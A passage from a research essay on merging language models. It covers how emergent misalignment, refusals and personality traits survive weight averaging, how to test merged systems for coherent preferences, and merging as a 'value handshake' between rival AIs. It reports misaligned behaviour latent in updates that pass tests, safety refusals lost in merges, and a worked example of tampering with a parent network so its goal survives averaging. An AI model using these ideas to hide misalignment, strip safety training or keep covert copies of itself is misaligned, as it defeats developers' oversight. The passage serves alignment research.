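Zhou and Rodolà rescaled the partner's update, in each part of the network, to the same size as the original adapter's, then combined the two updates by the usual formula, (1 − λ)Δ₁ + λΔ₂. Without this norm matching, a partner with a tiny update would barely affect the result at λ = ½, and one with a huge update would dominate it.

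### One misaligned parent or two

They merged the medical adapter with either the financial one, which is also broadly misaligned, or a benign adapter trained on an unrelated task:

| Broad misalignment retained | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 84% | 96% | 95% |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen, benign partner | 78% | 51% | 10% | 1% |
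| Llama, benign partner | 77% | 30% | 5% | 1% |
| First parent's share of the mix | 90% | 75% | 60% | 50% |

For the misaligned partner, 100% would mean a rate linearly interpolated between the two parents' rates. The merged models came fairly close to that at every λ.

This is probably because the two adapters produce broad misalignment in much the same way, so half of each update adds up to roughly one whole update. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared several models trained on different bad advice and ranked their attention heads by how much they contributed to misalignment. Three of the top five were the same in every model. Nadaf measured a similarity of 0.90 between the ways the medical, financial and extreme-sports adapters shift a model's internal activations, compared with 0.11 for random adapters.

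Even a trait that all the merged models share may not survive, though. Nadaf also combined four bad-advice adapters. The combination raised the probability of misaligned answers, but three of the four adapters each raised it more on their own.

### Half the update, much less than half the trait

With a benign partner, the merged model retained less of the misalignment than the first parent's share in the average at every λ. At λ = ½, it retained 1%. It would have retained half if it had inherited each tendency in proportion to λ, or if a coin toss had decided which parent gave each answer, so the result rules out both explanations.

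The merged model's policy could still be close to the product of its parents' policies. Suppose one parent gives a harmful answer 20% of the time and the benign parent does so once in 10,000 answers. Their odds of a harmful answer are 0.25 and 0.0001. An equal product takes the geometric mean of these odds, 0.005, so the combined model gives a harmful answer about 0.5% of the time, a fortieth of the first parent's rate. If both parents had a rate of 20%, so would the product. A preference can therefore be inherited at exactly half strength and still almost disappear from behaviour. This matches the experiment only roughly, because the same numbers predict a retention of about 51% at λ = 0.1, where both models kept nearly 80%.

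The scoring may also exaggerate the fall. With a cutoff of 30, if merging raised the alignment score of every harmful answer from 25 to 35, the misalignment rate would drop to zero although the answers had barely changed. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) points out that a measure with a cutoff can jump while the underlying quantity changes gradually. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the measured effect of a different intervention grew from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points as the cutoff rose from 20 to 40. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different scores, so the misalignment rate mostly counted how often the judge gave one particular score.

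Zhou and Rodolà recomputed their results with alignment cutoffs from 20 to 50, but that check covered which trait fades first, not how far the broad trait falls.

Traits appear to change more gradually when they are rated on a scale. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) trained copies of a model to have high or low levels of five personality traits, such as agreeableness. They added one trait's update to the original model at various strengths and had a judge rate the result from 1 to 5. The rating rose steadily with the strength of the update (correlation above 0.9). When they added updates for all five traits at once, the average correlation fell to 0.58. A high correlation doesn't prove that half an update gives half a trait, and these traits aren't misalignment. Still, the 1% figure is best read as how often answers cross a threshold, and it may be a poor measure of how much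 of the underlying tendency is left.

### The narrow harm lasts longer

Broad misalignment faded faster than the narrow behaviour the adapter was trained on. At λ = 0.4, the Qwen medical adapter kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its harmful medical answers. Across four adapters and seven values of λ, the gap was statistically significant in 22 of 28 cases and never significantly reversed. Two other benign partners, one trained on mathematics and one on retrieving information, gave similar results on Llama.

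Testing on general questions could mislead a developer who has merged a suspicious adapter with a benign one, because the broad misalignment may have gone while some of the bad medical advice remains. The remedy is to test the merged model in the field where the suspicious adapter was trained, but a developer who downloaded the adapter may not know that field. The danger is greatest at intermediate values of λ, because both traits were close to zero by λ = ½ when Zhou and Rodolà compared merging rules.

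The gap between the broad and narrow traits varies. With a random adapter as the partner and λ = 0.25, the Qwen medical adapter kept 38% of the broad trait and 67% of the narrow one, but the Qwen financial adapter kept 87% and 88%. The gap also appeared when the researchers merged the mathematics adapter at its natural size, so norm matching doesn't seem to cause it. The retrieval adapter at its natural size removed both traits even when it made up only 10% of the mix.

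The narrow trait seems to last longer because it is stored more redundantly. Zhou and Rodolà deleted random entries from an unmerged adapter's update. With 60% of the entries left, the narrow trait kept about 30% of its strength on Qwen and 20% on Llama, while the broad one never kept more than about 10%. Keeping only the largest quarter of the entries on Qwen preserved 74% of the broad trait, so it isn't stored in small changes that merging happens to lose.

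The order in which models learn the two traits may also matter. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models had learned an average of 93% of the narrow task before broad misalignment appeared. Diluting an update through averaging may partly resemble undoing the last stage of training, although averaging with a benign model also changes the update's direction.

### An ability that no merge reached

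Some abilities appear only when a model learns two tasks together. Zhou and Rodolà's example is the activation oracle, an adapter that lets a language model answer questions about another model's internal activations. One parent had learned to classify activations, and the other had learned to answer questions about hidden instructions. A third oracle had trained on both tasks.

The oracles had to name a secret word that another model had learned to conceal, a task none of them had practised. The jointly trained oracle succeeded 23.7% of the time. Neither parent exceeded 9.5%, and the merges scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best merge kept 84% of the joint oracle's classification skill, after allowing for chance, but only 53% of its ability to find the word.

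The explanation is partly geometric. Any weighted sum of two updates lies in the plane that contains them both. If one parent's update points east and the other's points north, a weighted merge can reach any point on the ground but none above it. The joint oracle's update pointed mostly upward. On Qwen3-8B, its projection onto the plane accounted for only 37% of its squared length, which puts the update at an angle of about 53 degrees to the plane. Choosing separate weights for each part of the network raised the share only to 40%.

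Very different parameters can compute the same function, so geometry alone wouldn't prove that the ability was out of reach. The researchers therefore started from the nearest point in the plane and gradually restored the missing vertical part. The success rate rose in almost a straight line from 9.7% to 23.7%. With only the vertical part, the model found no words. They also tried TIES, a merging rule that drops the smallest changes, chooses a sign for each parameter where the updates disagree, and averages only the changes with that sign. TIES can leave the plane, but it did no better.

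If a goal depends on two lessons being learned together, merging two agents that each learned one of them may not produce it. It's less clear that misalignment works this way. Nadaf found that training on four kinds of bad data together made misaligned answers more probable than merging four separately trained adapters did. But joint training also made aligned answers more probable, and the merged model showed a stronger preference for misaligned over aligned answers.

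### Adding and subtracting traits

Developers can also add the update for a single trait to a model or subtract it. Song and Zheng describe subtraction as a way to remove unwanted behaviour such as toxicity. In contrastive weight steering, Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger train one copy of a model to show a trait and another to show its opposite, then use the difference between their updates. This should cancel whatever the two copies learned in common, such as the style of the training examples. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, use a similar contrast to control writing style.

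Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, compared the contrastive method with ordinary updates on Llama-3.1-8B. A judge scored each trait from 0 to 100. For subtraction, the prompts tried to bring the trait out:

| Edit | Before | Ordinary update | Contrastive update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "evil" | 0 | 96 | 91 |
| Add sycophancy | 4 | 90 | 87 |
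| Subtract "evil" | 95 | 9 | 2 |
| Subtract sycophancy | 92 | 32 | 25 |
| Subtract hallucination | 98 | 26 | 3 |

These effects are large in both directions, but the contrastive subtraction of hallucination also reduced the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 77% to 0.3%. Subtracting all three ordinary updates at once removed less hallucination than subtracting only one, leaving a score of 45 instead of 26.

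The traits also overlap. Perin and colleagues developed a method that builds an update from a model's activations without fine-tuning the model. When they used it to subtract only hallucination, the score for "evil" fell from 95 to 26 and the score for sycophancy fell from 92 to 51. Two parties who agree to remove one trait from a successor could therefore change others they never discussed.

Sycophancy may be unusually easy to edit. Noël traced it to a single weight matrix in ten of eleven open models in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*. Weakening the main direction in that matrix reduced sycophancy, and strengthening it increased sycophancy. In such models, the effect of a merge on sycophancy may depend mostly on how the merge changes that one matrix.

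### Losing safety training

Refusing dangerous requests is also a learned trait, and developers usually want a merge to keep it. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the parameters of two copies of Gemma-3-1B. They trained one to grade how harmful a medical prompt is and the other to refuse harmful prompts, including disguised ones.

| Model | Correct harm grades | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
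|---|---|---|---|
| Grading parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Refusing parent | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Equal average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |

The averaged model kept 92% of one parent's refusals, although the other parent almost never refused. So a trait that only one parent has can survive an equal merge nearly intact. The product rule is a poor guide here, because averaging the log-odds of the parents' overall refusal rates would give a rate of about 20%.

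Choudhary and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the size of the updates. The refusing parent was trained on far more examples, and its updates were four to five times as large as the grading parent's in every layer. Zhou and Rodolà's norm matching removes this kind of difference. But when Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing parent on as few examples as the grading parent, the average still kept 76% of the refusals and only 14% of the correct grades. The average did worse at grading than guessing would. Grading may be more fragile because it requires choosing precisely among four answers.

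Refusal survives poorly in merges of many models. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) merged five adapters, one trained on safety and the others on skills such as coding. Their largest merged model, with 4 billion parameters, refused at most 25.5% of harmful requests with simple averaging and up to 68.5% with TIES. Simple averaging gives the safety adapter only a fifth of the weight, whereas TIES avoids some of this dilution. But Zhou and Rodolà found that, with two adapters, TIES was among the rules that preserved the least broad misalignment. On Qwen at λ = 0.1, it kept 48%, compared with 85% for ordinary averaging. Neither result alone is a good basis for choosing a merging rule.

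All of Zhou and Rodolà's merges used adapters, so their findings might not apply when every parameter changes. Some evidence suggests that the basic pattern still holds. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged whole instruction-tuned models with the base models they came from. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic language fell toward the base model's level, while scores for hazardous knowledge stayed nearly flat. The merged models kept knowledge that both parents had but lost a restraint that only the instruction-tuned parent had. It is still unknown whether broad misalignment fades before narrow harm in such merges.

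Developers can avoid some of the loss by merging selectively. *SafeMERGE* (2025) finds the layers where fine-tuning has damaged a model's safety and merges only those layers with their counterparts in a safe model. On four language models, this gave the best balance of safety and skill among the methods tested.

### Did the merge weaken a goal or a habit?

A misalignment rate measures how often a model gives harmful answers, but two models with the same rate can misbehave in different ways. One might recommend crimes while the other belittles women. If a merge of the two keeps 95% of the rate, it could do either or both. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures separate kinds of misbehaviour for this reason. The rate also depends on the questions asked. In Nadaf's experiments, a misaligned model gave no harmful answers to some questions and harmful answers nearly half the time to others.

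The order in which the traits fade is better evidence about goals. If the medical adapter gave bad advice because it wanted people to come to harm, weakening that goal should reduce its harmful answers on every subject. But the Qwen merge kept 37% of the harmful medical answers and only 10% of the others, which suggests that some of the bad advice was a habit with no wider purpose. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) provides similar evidence, reporting that models could still learn the narrow harmful behaviour just as well after the weights associated with emergent misalignment were removed.

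However, a single weakened goal could produce the same pattern if medical questions brought it out more strongly than general ones. Nadaf also found a closer link between the two traits. Throughout training, Nadaf blocked a set of internal directions associated with reckless characters. This reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but it also eliminated the narrow behaviour. Nadaf warns that both measurements used the same alignment score, so they aren't independent.

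One way to distinguish a goal from a habit would be to ask the merged model medical questions whose correct answers would do harm, such as a would-be poisoner's question about a dose. A model with the goal of harming people has a reason to answer correctly, while a model with a habit of giving bad medical advice would get the answer wrong.

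## Whether the merged system has coherent preferences

The poisoner's question tests for one suspected goal. To check for a compromise goal, researchers need to collect a merged system's choices among many outcomes and see whether a single utility function explains them. People call this a test of coherence, but the word covers several properties, and a system can have some without the others.

An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or considers them equally good. They are transitive if an agent that prefers the vivid summary to the lively one, and the lively one to the dull one, also prefers the vivid one to the dull one. If an agent's preferences over a finite list of options have both properties, a utility function can represent them by giving preferred options higher numbers, and only the order of those numbers is meaningful. Fit is how well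 a utility function estimated from some of the agent's choices predicts its other choices. Decisiveness is how far its choices are from 50-50, and self-agreement is whether it gives compatible answers when asked the same question again.

A summariser that is indifferent between all summaries and picks at random has complete and transitive preferences. A utility function that gives every summary the same number fits them perfectly. But the summariser's decisiveness is zero, and it often chooses differently when the same comparison is repeated. Another summariser might always choose vivid summaries over lively ones, lively over dull, and dull over vivid. It is perfectly decisive and never changes its answers, but no utility function fits its preferences because they form a cycle.

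### Fitting a utility function to a language model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to measure language models' preferences. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked each model which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair several times in both orders and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

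They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below t. If both variances are 1, a difference of 1 between the means gives a 76% chance of choosing the better outcome, and a difference of 2 gives 92%. The fitting procedure works backwards from the observed frequencies to the means and variances.

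This gives the sizes of the differences between outcomes, which a weighted sum needs and a bare ranking doesn't provide. But the differences are measured in units of the model's own noise, so a large one shows that the model's choice is predictable, and only indirectly that its preference is strong. The same is true of the margins of reward models.

Larger models were more decisive, and for the largest, the chance that three sampled choices formed a cycle was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop value systems as they get larger. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Critics generally accept that the fit is good and mostly question what it means.

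One objection is that a model with no preference still has to answer "A" or "B", so weak associations with the wording may determine its answer. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, cite an experiment in which Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, and GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

Another is that real preferences should carry over to altered options. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, varying the degree of whatever made it attractive or unattractive. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. As an outcome improves, a coherent model should never choose it less often. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 met this condition in 41% of cases and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini in 54%. With reasoning on, the figures rose to 59% and 74%. One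 small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure, so these figures don't mean that half the models' choices were incoherent. But the smaller model's higher scores do count against the idea that coherence simply grows with scale.

A model's stated preferences may also have little to do with how it acts. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) makes this criticism of Mazeika and colleagues' method, and reports that using models' preferred outcomes as incentives for better work had no reliable effect. A merged system could therefore state utilities that lie between those of its parents but behave like only one of them on real tasks.

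The sizes of stated preferences may be inconsistent with one another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models what a person would pay for various items. The difference between two prices should equal what the person would pay to exchange one item for the other, but no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. The models were judging a user's preferences, not their own, but a merged system's own preferences should pass a similar test before anyone describes them as a weighted sum.

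### Agents made of agents

If a merged network still contained both parent agents as distinct parts, whether it had coherent preferences would depend on how those parts reached decisions.

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) represent each agent by the probabilities it gives to outcomes. They define its utility for an outcome as the logarithm of that probability, so an agent prefers the outcomes it is more likely to produce. They then ask when every agent would expect more utility from the combined policy than from acting alone.

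If the agents average their probabilities, which amounts to tossing a coin for who decides, they can't all gain. The average is at least as spread out as the original distributions are on average, so it puts probability on outcomes that some agents dislike. If they multiply their probabilities (the product rule), they can all gain, but only with three or more possible outcomes. With two outcomes, the combined probability lies between the agents' original probabilities, so at least one agent gets less of the outcome it favours.

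The earlier example with options A, B and C shows how hard this test is to pass. Both parents lose under the equal product, where each expects a reward of 1.23, compared with 1.67 when acting alone. If C is worth 4 to each parent instead of 1.5, both gain slightly, from 3.70 to 3.73. Both parents now like C best, and although each sometimes picks a worse option, the other rarely picks the same one, so the product makes those choices less likely. Lee and colleagues also construct groups of agents for which no positive weights make every agent better off.

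Two rivals shouldn't reject a merger just because it fails this test. The test compares the merger with acting alone, which here means having complete control, and neither rival expects that. In the original example, a coin toss over who decides gives each parent 1.17, so both still prefer the product. The theory also covers only one decision at a time, and in the corridor example, a sensible compromise at each step still led to dithering.

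Voting can make a group incoherent even if its members aren't. Suppose three agents rank the summaries as follows:

- **Agent 1:** vivid, lively, dull.
- **Agent 2:** lively, dull, vivid.
- **Agent 3:** dull, vivid, lively.

Suppose three agents compare a vivid, a lively and a dull summary. Two of them prefer vivid to lively, two prefer lively to dull, and two prefer dull to vivid. A system that follows the majority will pay a little for each swap around this cycle, then end up with the summary it started with and less money. A weighted sum of the agents' utilities can't produce such a cycle, because it gives each summary one number. Majority rule between two agents can't produce one either, because they agree or tie.

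Two agents who can each veto a change have a different problem. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth describes a committee that changes its pizza only if all its members agree. His later post *Why Not Subagents?* gives an example in which John and David share a pizza. These are their utilities for three of the toppings:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

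The pair will swap mushroom for pepperoni, but they won't swap anchovy for either, or either for anchovy, because one of them always objects. Their preferences are therefore incomplete. We can't treat the missing preferences as ties, because then mushroom and pepperoni would both tie with anchovy, and so with each other. Since the pair never accepts a pizza that either member likes less, nobody can take their money by leading them through a circle of trades. Wentworth originally concluded that such a committee was a reasonable alternative to a utility maximiser.

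The later post withdraws this conclusion, because the members can do better by making a deal in advance. John agrees to let mushroom become anchovy, and David agrees to let anchovy become pepperoni. Suppose each promise shifts 10% of their expected pizzas. The chance of anchovy stays the same, and 10% moves from mushroom to pepperoni, so David and John each gain 0.1. If one kind of offer comes up more often, they can make each promise binding with a probability chosen so that the shifts match. The deal fills the gaps in their preferences, so the committee becomes a utility maximiser.

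This argument needs members who can foresee the offers, roughly agree on how likely they are, and keep their promises. An averaged network probably has no such members. Averaging combines the parents' parameters into one set, so neither parent remains to veto a change or sign a contract. Further training might fill the gaps instead, as the post suggests, but merging alone gives no reason to expect it.

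Forced choices can't detect this kind of gap, because the model starts with neither option. A better test would give the merged summariser a draft and offer to replace it. If it keeps the dull draft when offered the vivid one and the vivid draft when offered the dull one, it might be indifferent or its preferences might be incomplete. Raising the vivid summary's approval score from 10 to 11, as before, separates these cases. An agent that weighs approval and faithfulness equally will then give up the dull draft, while one that acts like a committee with vetoes will still keep it.

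### How a good fit can hide a mixture

Research on merging usually reports average scores, which always rank a fixed set of options transitively, however erratic the model's behaviour. If the vivid summary averages 6, the lively one 5 and the dull one 4, then vivid ranks above lively, lively above dull, and vivid above dull. Fitted utilities are also transitive by construction, so intransitive preferences can show up only as a poor fit.

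A utility function can sometimes fit the choices of a system that has no single set of preferences. For example, a system might toss a fair coin before each choice to decide whether to act as the parent that values approval or the one that values faithfulness. The parents disagree about every pair of summaries in the original table, so this system splits 50-50 on all of them. A utility function that gives all three summaries the same value fits these choices perfectly, and we can see that it is wrong only when the system chooses from all three at once. The system then never picks the lively summary, since neither parent likes it best, whereas an indifferent agent would pick it a third of the time and an agent that weighted the parents' values equally would always pick it.

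Pooling over different framings can also make preferences look ordered when they aren't. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose the morally worse of two acts that violated different values, such as loyalty and fairness. Six sets of acts, each presented in two orders, gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. A single ranking matched the majority choice for every pair in 36 of these sets, but with probabilities of at least 90% in only 8. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the presentation order changed the ranking or whether there was one.

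Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's choice probabilities over its 12 sets. Four of the five models appeared to have a transitive ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. Averaging removed most of the evidence of instability, though the fifth model shows that it doesn't guarantee a transitive ranking. The researchers read the probabilities from each model's first word of output with reasoning turned off, so the models might have been steadier if allowed to reason first.

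A merged summariser's preferences could change with the wording of a request if "digest" brought out one parent's habits and "summary" the other's. Its choices under each word might fit a utility function very well, and so might the pooled choices. Researchers therefore need to fit a utility function to the choices under each wording separately and compare the results. They need to do the same for different sets of options and for early and late stages of a task.

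### Adding an update to a finished model

*Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about what happens to preferences when developers combine updates. It compares training a finished assistant directly with *grafting*, in which developers train an update on the assistant's base model, which has been through pretraining only, and then add that update to the assistant. The training data were invented documents describing an AI with an unusual trait, such as a strong concern for animal welfare or a habit of promoting itself.

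Grafting adds an update at full strength rather than averaging two agents with rival goals, so it can't show whether such an average has a compromise goal. But the grafted model combines two separately learned changes to the same base model, one from the documents and one from the assistant's training, so it shows how well one set of preferences survives when another update is added.

Nutter and colleagues fitted a Thurstonian model to 12,500 choices between pairs from a list of 500 items. They measured decisiveness as the average of |2P − 1| over all pairs, where P is the fitted probability of choosing one of the items. On a scale from 0 to 100, a score of 65.3 means choosing the favoured item about 83% of the time on average.

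| Model and training | Before | Grafted | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, four traits | 65.3 | 44.5 | 33.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, four traits | 84.8 | 73.3 | 41.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one trait | 67.7 | 63.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, five false facts | 65.3 | 60.1 | 30.6 |

Grafting lowered decisiveness every time, but by less than direct training did. One reason might be that grafting sometimes had a weaker effect. On Llama, the grafted models scored 42.5 for showing the intended traits, compared with 74.6 after direct training and 27.2 before either. But this can't be the whole explanation. At an earlier stage of direct training on the false facts, the model believed them about as strongly as the grafted model did, yet its decisiveness was 33.1, compared with 60.1 for the grafted model.

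Nutter and colleagues also grafted a tendency toward emergent misalignment, using bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Direct training on these made 15% and 17% of answers to general questions misaligned, respectively. At its normal strength, the grafted update made only 0.13% of answers misaligned for the medical data and none for the financial data. Tripling the strength of the medical update raised the rate to 15.8%, and the financial update reached 12.2% at two and a half times its normal strength. Most answers stayed intelligible. The grafted update was slightly larger than the one from direct training, so its size doesn't explain the weak effect. They suggest that the update had less effect because it was learned on different parameters from those it was added to.

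A model can pass a test for misalignment while containing an update that would make it fail at a higher strength. A later merge that adds more of the same update, or a similar one, might cause the misaligned behaviour to appear.

Merging two rivals would make decisiveness harder to interpret, because it should fall even in a perfect compromise. Suppose both parents score 65.3, and their utilities are unrelated and follow bell curves. A merged system that maximises the equal average, with the same noise as its parents, would score only about 55, because one parent's likes would partly cancel the other's dislikes. If the parents' utilities were exact opposites, it would score zero. Researchers therefore have to compare a merge's decisiveness with the score predicted by the weighted sum, not with its parents' scores.

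### Parents that already contradict themselves

A merged system may also inherit incoherence from its parents. Graham and colleagues asked models 175 questions, 20 times each, and had another language model group the answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from two different groups. They chose short, clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers, so that ambiguity and indifference would seldom explain a contradiction. Models could also say they had no preference, which counted as consistent if they said it every time.

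They measured incoherence by entropy,

H = −Σ p_k · log p_k,

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. It is zero if all 20 answers are compatible. Current models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code, the standard recipe for emergent misalignment, averaged 0.89. When asked who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. Another fine-tuned copy, reported to have adopted the persona of Hitler, was as likely to name Hitler when users asked "Who am I?" as when they asked who *it* was. Graham and colleagues conclude that it tends to bring up Hitler in any context and has no coherent persona.

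For comparison, a fair coin toss between two perfectly consistent parents that always disagree has an entropy of about 0.69. The model trained on insecure code therefore contradicts itself more, on average, than such a mixture would. If researchers merged this model with another and found contradictions, they would need to test both parents before attributing the contradictions to the merge.

Some of this incoherence may come from general damage to the models. The two most incoherent models, trained on insecure code and on reward hacking, also lost 16 and 20 points on a test of school mathematics. But other fine-tuned models contradicted themselves without losing any mathematical ability. The researchers tried mixing ordinary data into the training of only two models, both taught politically slanted economics, and it restored normal consistency in both. Models trained with ordinary data mixed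 in would probably be better parents for a merging experiment.

Daniel Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern with decisiveness in *your model organisms might be fried*. They tested models that other researchers had deliberately given some fault to study it. Nearly all were much less decisive than the models they came from, although most still did well on a standard test of knowledge. A commenter on the post thought the drop in decisiveness might be real but the other evidence of damage was weak.

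Conclusions about how consistently a model agrees with itself depend heavily on the measure. Hägele and colleagues reported that models become less coherent with scale, measuring incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from random variation. Graham and colleagues show that on this measure, a model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine scores 1, the maximum incoherence, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. When they reanalysed three families of models with four other measures, the larger models scored as more consistent.

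### An experiment on rival goals

It isn't clear whether anyone has fitted utility functions to two agents with rival goals and to a series of parameter averages between them, though the tools to do so already exist. Nutter and colleagues come fairly close, but they leave combinations of more than one document-trained adapter to future work.

Researchers would start by training two copies of one model toward different, known preferences. Mazeika and colleagues have shown this is possible by training a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly. Each parent would then need to pass tests of competence and self-agreement. Next, they would average the parents at λ = ¼, ½ and ¾, and fit utilities over the same list of outcomes for the three merges, the two parents and the starting model. At 12,500 choices per model, this would require 75,000 one-letter answers.

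The starting model matters because the parents inherit most of their preferences from it. Any mixture of the two would predict many of the merge's choices just by predicting what all the models have in common. The test should therefore use the changes from the starting model's utilities:

u_λ − u₀ ≈ b₁(u₁ − u₀) + b₂(u₂ − u₀).

Here u₀, u₁, u₂ and u_λ are the fitted utilities of the starting model, the parents and the merge, each shifted to average zero. The researchers would estimate b₁ and b₂ on some outcomes and use them to predict the merge's choices among other outcomes. The ratio of b₂ to b₁ gives the relative weight of the parents' goals in the merge, which may differ from the ratio set by λ. If b₁ and b₂ add up to less than 1, either the merge has moved back toward the starting model or its choices have become noisier, which shrinks its fitted utilities because they are measured in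 units of noise.

Accurately predicting the merged model's utilities from a weighted sum of its parents' wouldn't be enough to show that it combines their preferences, because a model that follows one parent or the other by coin toss can also have fitted utilities between theirs. The weighted sum and the coin toss differ most when one parent cares much more than the other. Suppose one parent prefers x to y by 4 units and the other prefers y to x by 1, and each option's utility has a variance of 1. Under an equally weighted sum, the merged model prefers x by 1.5 units and chooses it 86% of the time. Under a coin toss, it chooses x only 62% of the time. Researchers could also sample the parents' answers at random to see what a coin toss would produce, and offer the merged model menus of three or more options.

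The results could then show whether the merged system has a compromise goal, an incoherent mixture of goals, or neither. With a compromise goal, the same b₁ and b₂ would predict choices across menus and framings, and their ratio would change smoothly with λ. With a mixture, b₁ and b₂ might predict choices between pairs but not from larger menus, or might need different values for different framings. If the merge lost even the preferences that both parents shared, as with the summariser whose preference for faithful summaries averaged to nothing, averaging would have damaged the goals instead of combining them. Researchers would also need to give the merged system real tasks in which the parents' goals conflict, since its stated preferences may not predict its actions.

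## Merging as a way to build successor systems

In a value handshake, two agents agree to replace themselves with a single successor. The successor must pursue the agreed goal and be good at its work. Each agent also needs a way to check that it pursues that goal, and some assurance that the other agent won't keep a copy of itself to compete with the successor.

### An exact calculation with an unreadable result

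If both parties have both parents' parameters and have agreed on λ, each can compute the child separately and compare the results number by number, so neither has to trust the other's arithmetic. They also have to settle practical details, such as how the parameters are laid out in the files. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model made by averaging two others, whose files could store equivalent parameters in different layouts. The developers converted both to a common layout before averaging, then checked the files they had written.

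Dai's idea of checking the successor during its construction could work if the parties build from a design they understand, but an averaged network has no such design. By watching the construction, the parties can confirm that the successor is the average of their parameters, but they learn no more about its goal than they would by examining the finished network.

Researchers can sometimes infer part of a network's training history from its parameters. *WARP* (2026) presents a method for estimating what proportion of a small language model's training data came from each domain. But even if the other party knew that a parent had trained on medical text, it wouldn't know whether the advice in that text was good or bad.

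A party could also tamper with its own parent before the merge. Suppose a summariser's preference for vivid summaries is ab, where a is the strength of a hidden unit that detects vividness and b is the weight of that unit in the final score. One parent has a = 1 and b = 1, and the other has a = 1 and b = −1. Their equal average has b = 0, so it has no preference for vividness. Suppose the first party then changes its parameters to a = ¼ and b = 4. Its summariser behaves as before, because ab is still 1. But the average now has a = 0.625 and b = 1.5, which gives a preference of about 0.94, nearly as strong as the first parent's. Comparing each parent with their shared starting network would probably expose a change this crude. The parties might have to supervise each other's training to catch subtler changes.

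Averaging has a better record on competence. *Command A* (2025) describes a 111-billion-parameter model that Cohere built by merging specialist models. The merged model lost an average of 1.8% of the specialists' performance, and a little further training at a low learning rate raised many scores to the specialists' level or above. If two agents agree to build a successor by averaging, they would have to verify this extra training too, because the successor would no longer be the average they both computed.

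Averaging makes the problem of rival copies worse. It leaves both parents intact, and it can give each party a copy of the other. With λ = ½,

θ₁ = 2θ_λ − θ₂,

so anyone who has the child and the second parent can calculate the first, apart from rounding errors. This is true even if a trusted third party does the averaging in secret. (With three or more parents, a party can recover only a weighted average of the others.)

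In Dai's proposal, the parties hand over everything they own, so a hidden copy of one of them would have few resources. But it's very hard to prove that no copy of a file exists. Even establishing what a known machine is running is hard. A contributor to the online discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code* suggests attaching a debugger to the processor, copying its memory and reverse-engineering the program, but considers this a hard and unsolved problem in general.

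### Merging between relatives

Few pairs of agents could merge by averaging their parameters, because averaging requires the same architecture and usually a shared pretrained ancestor. An AI built on Earth to make paperclips and one built in Andromeda to make thumbtacks would have neither. Humans couldn't merge this way either, because they don't have a list of parameters to average.

Agents that can merge by averaging their parameters are closely related, such as two fine-tuned copies of one model, so they may have less need to negotiate a merger of their values than unrelated agents do. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai points out that copies of one AI that all serve the same person could run much larger parts of the economy than a company does now, without merging or having explicit utility functions.

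Models with a common ancestor can still have rival owners. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a question posted on LessWrong in 2023, doubts that cooperating even with a near-copy is trivial, and expects most copies to side with the people who made them or work most closely with them. If so, the models most likely to agree to merge by averaging their parameters are two companies' versions of the same open model, because they share an ancestor and have something to bargain over.

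### Other ways to build the successor

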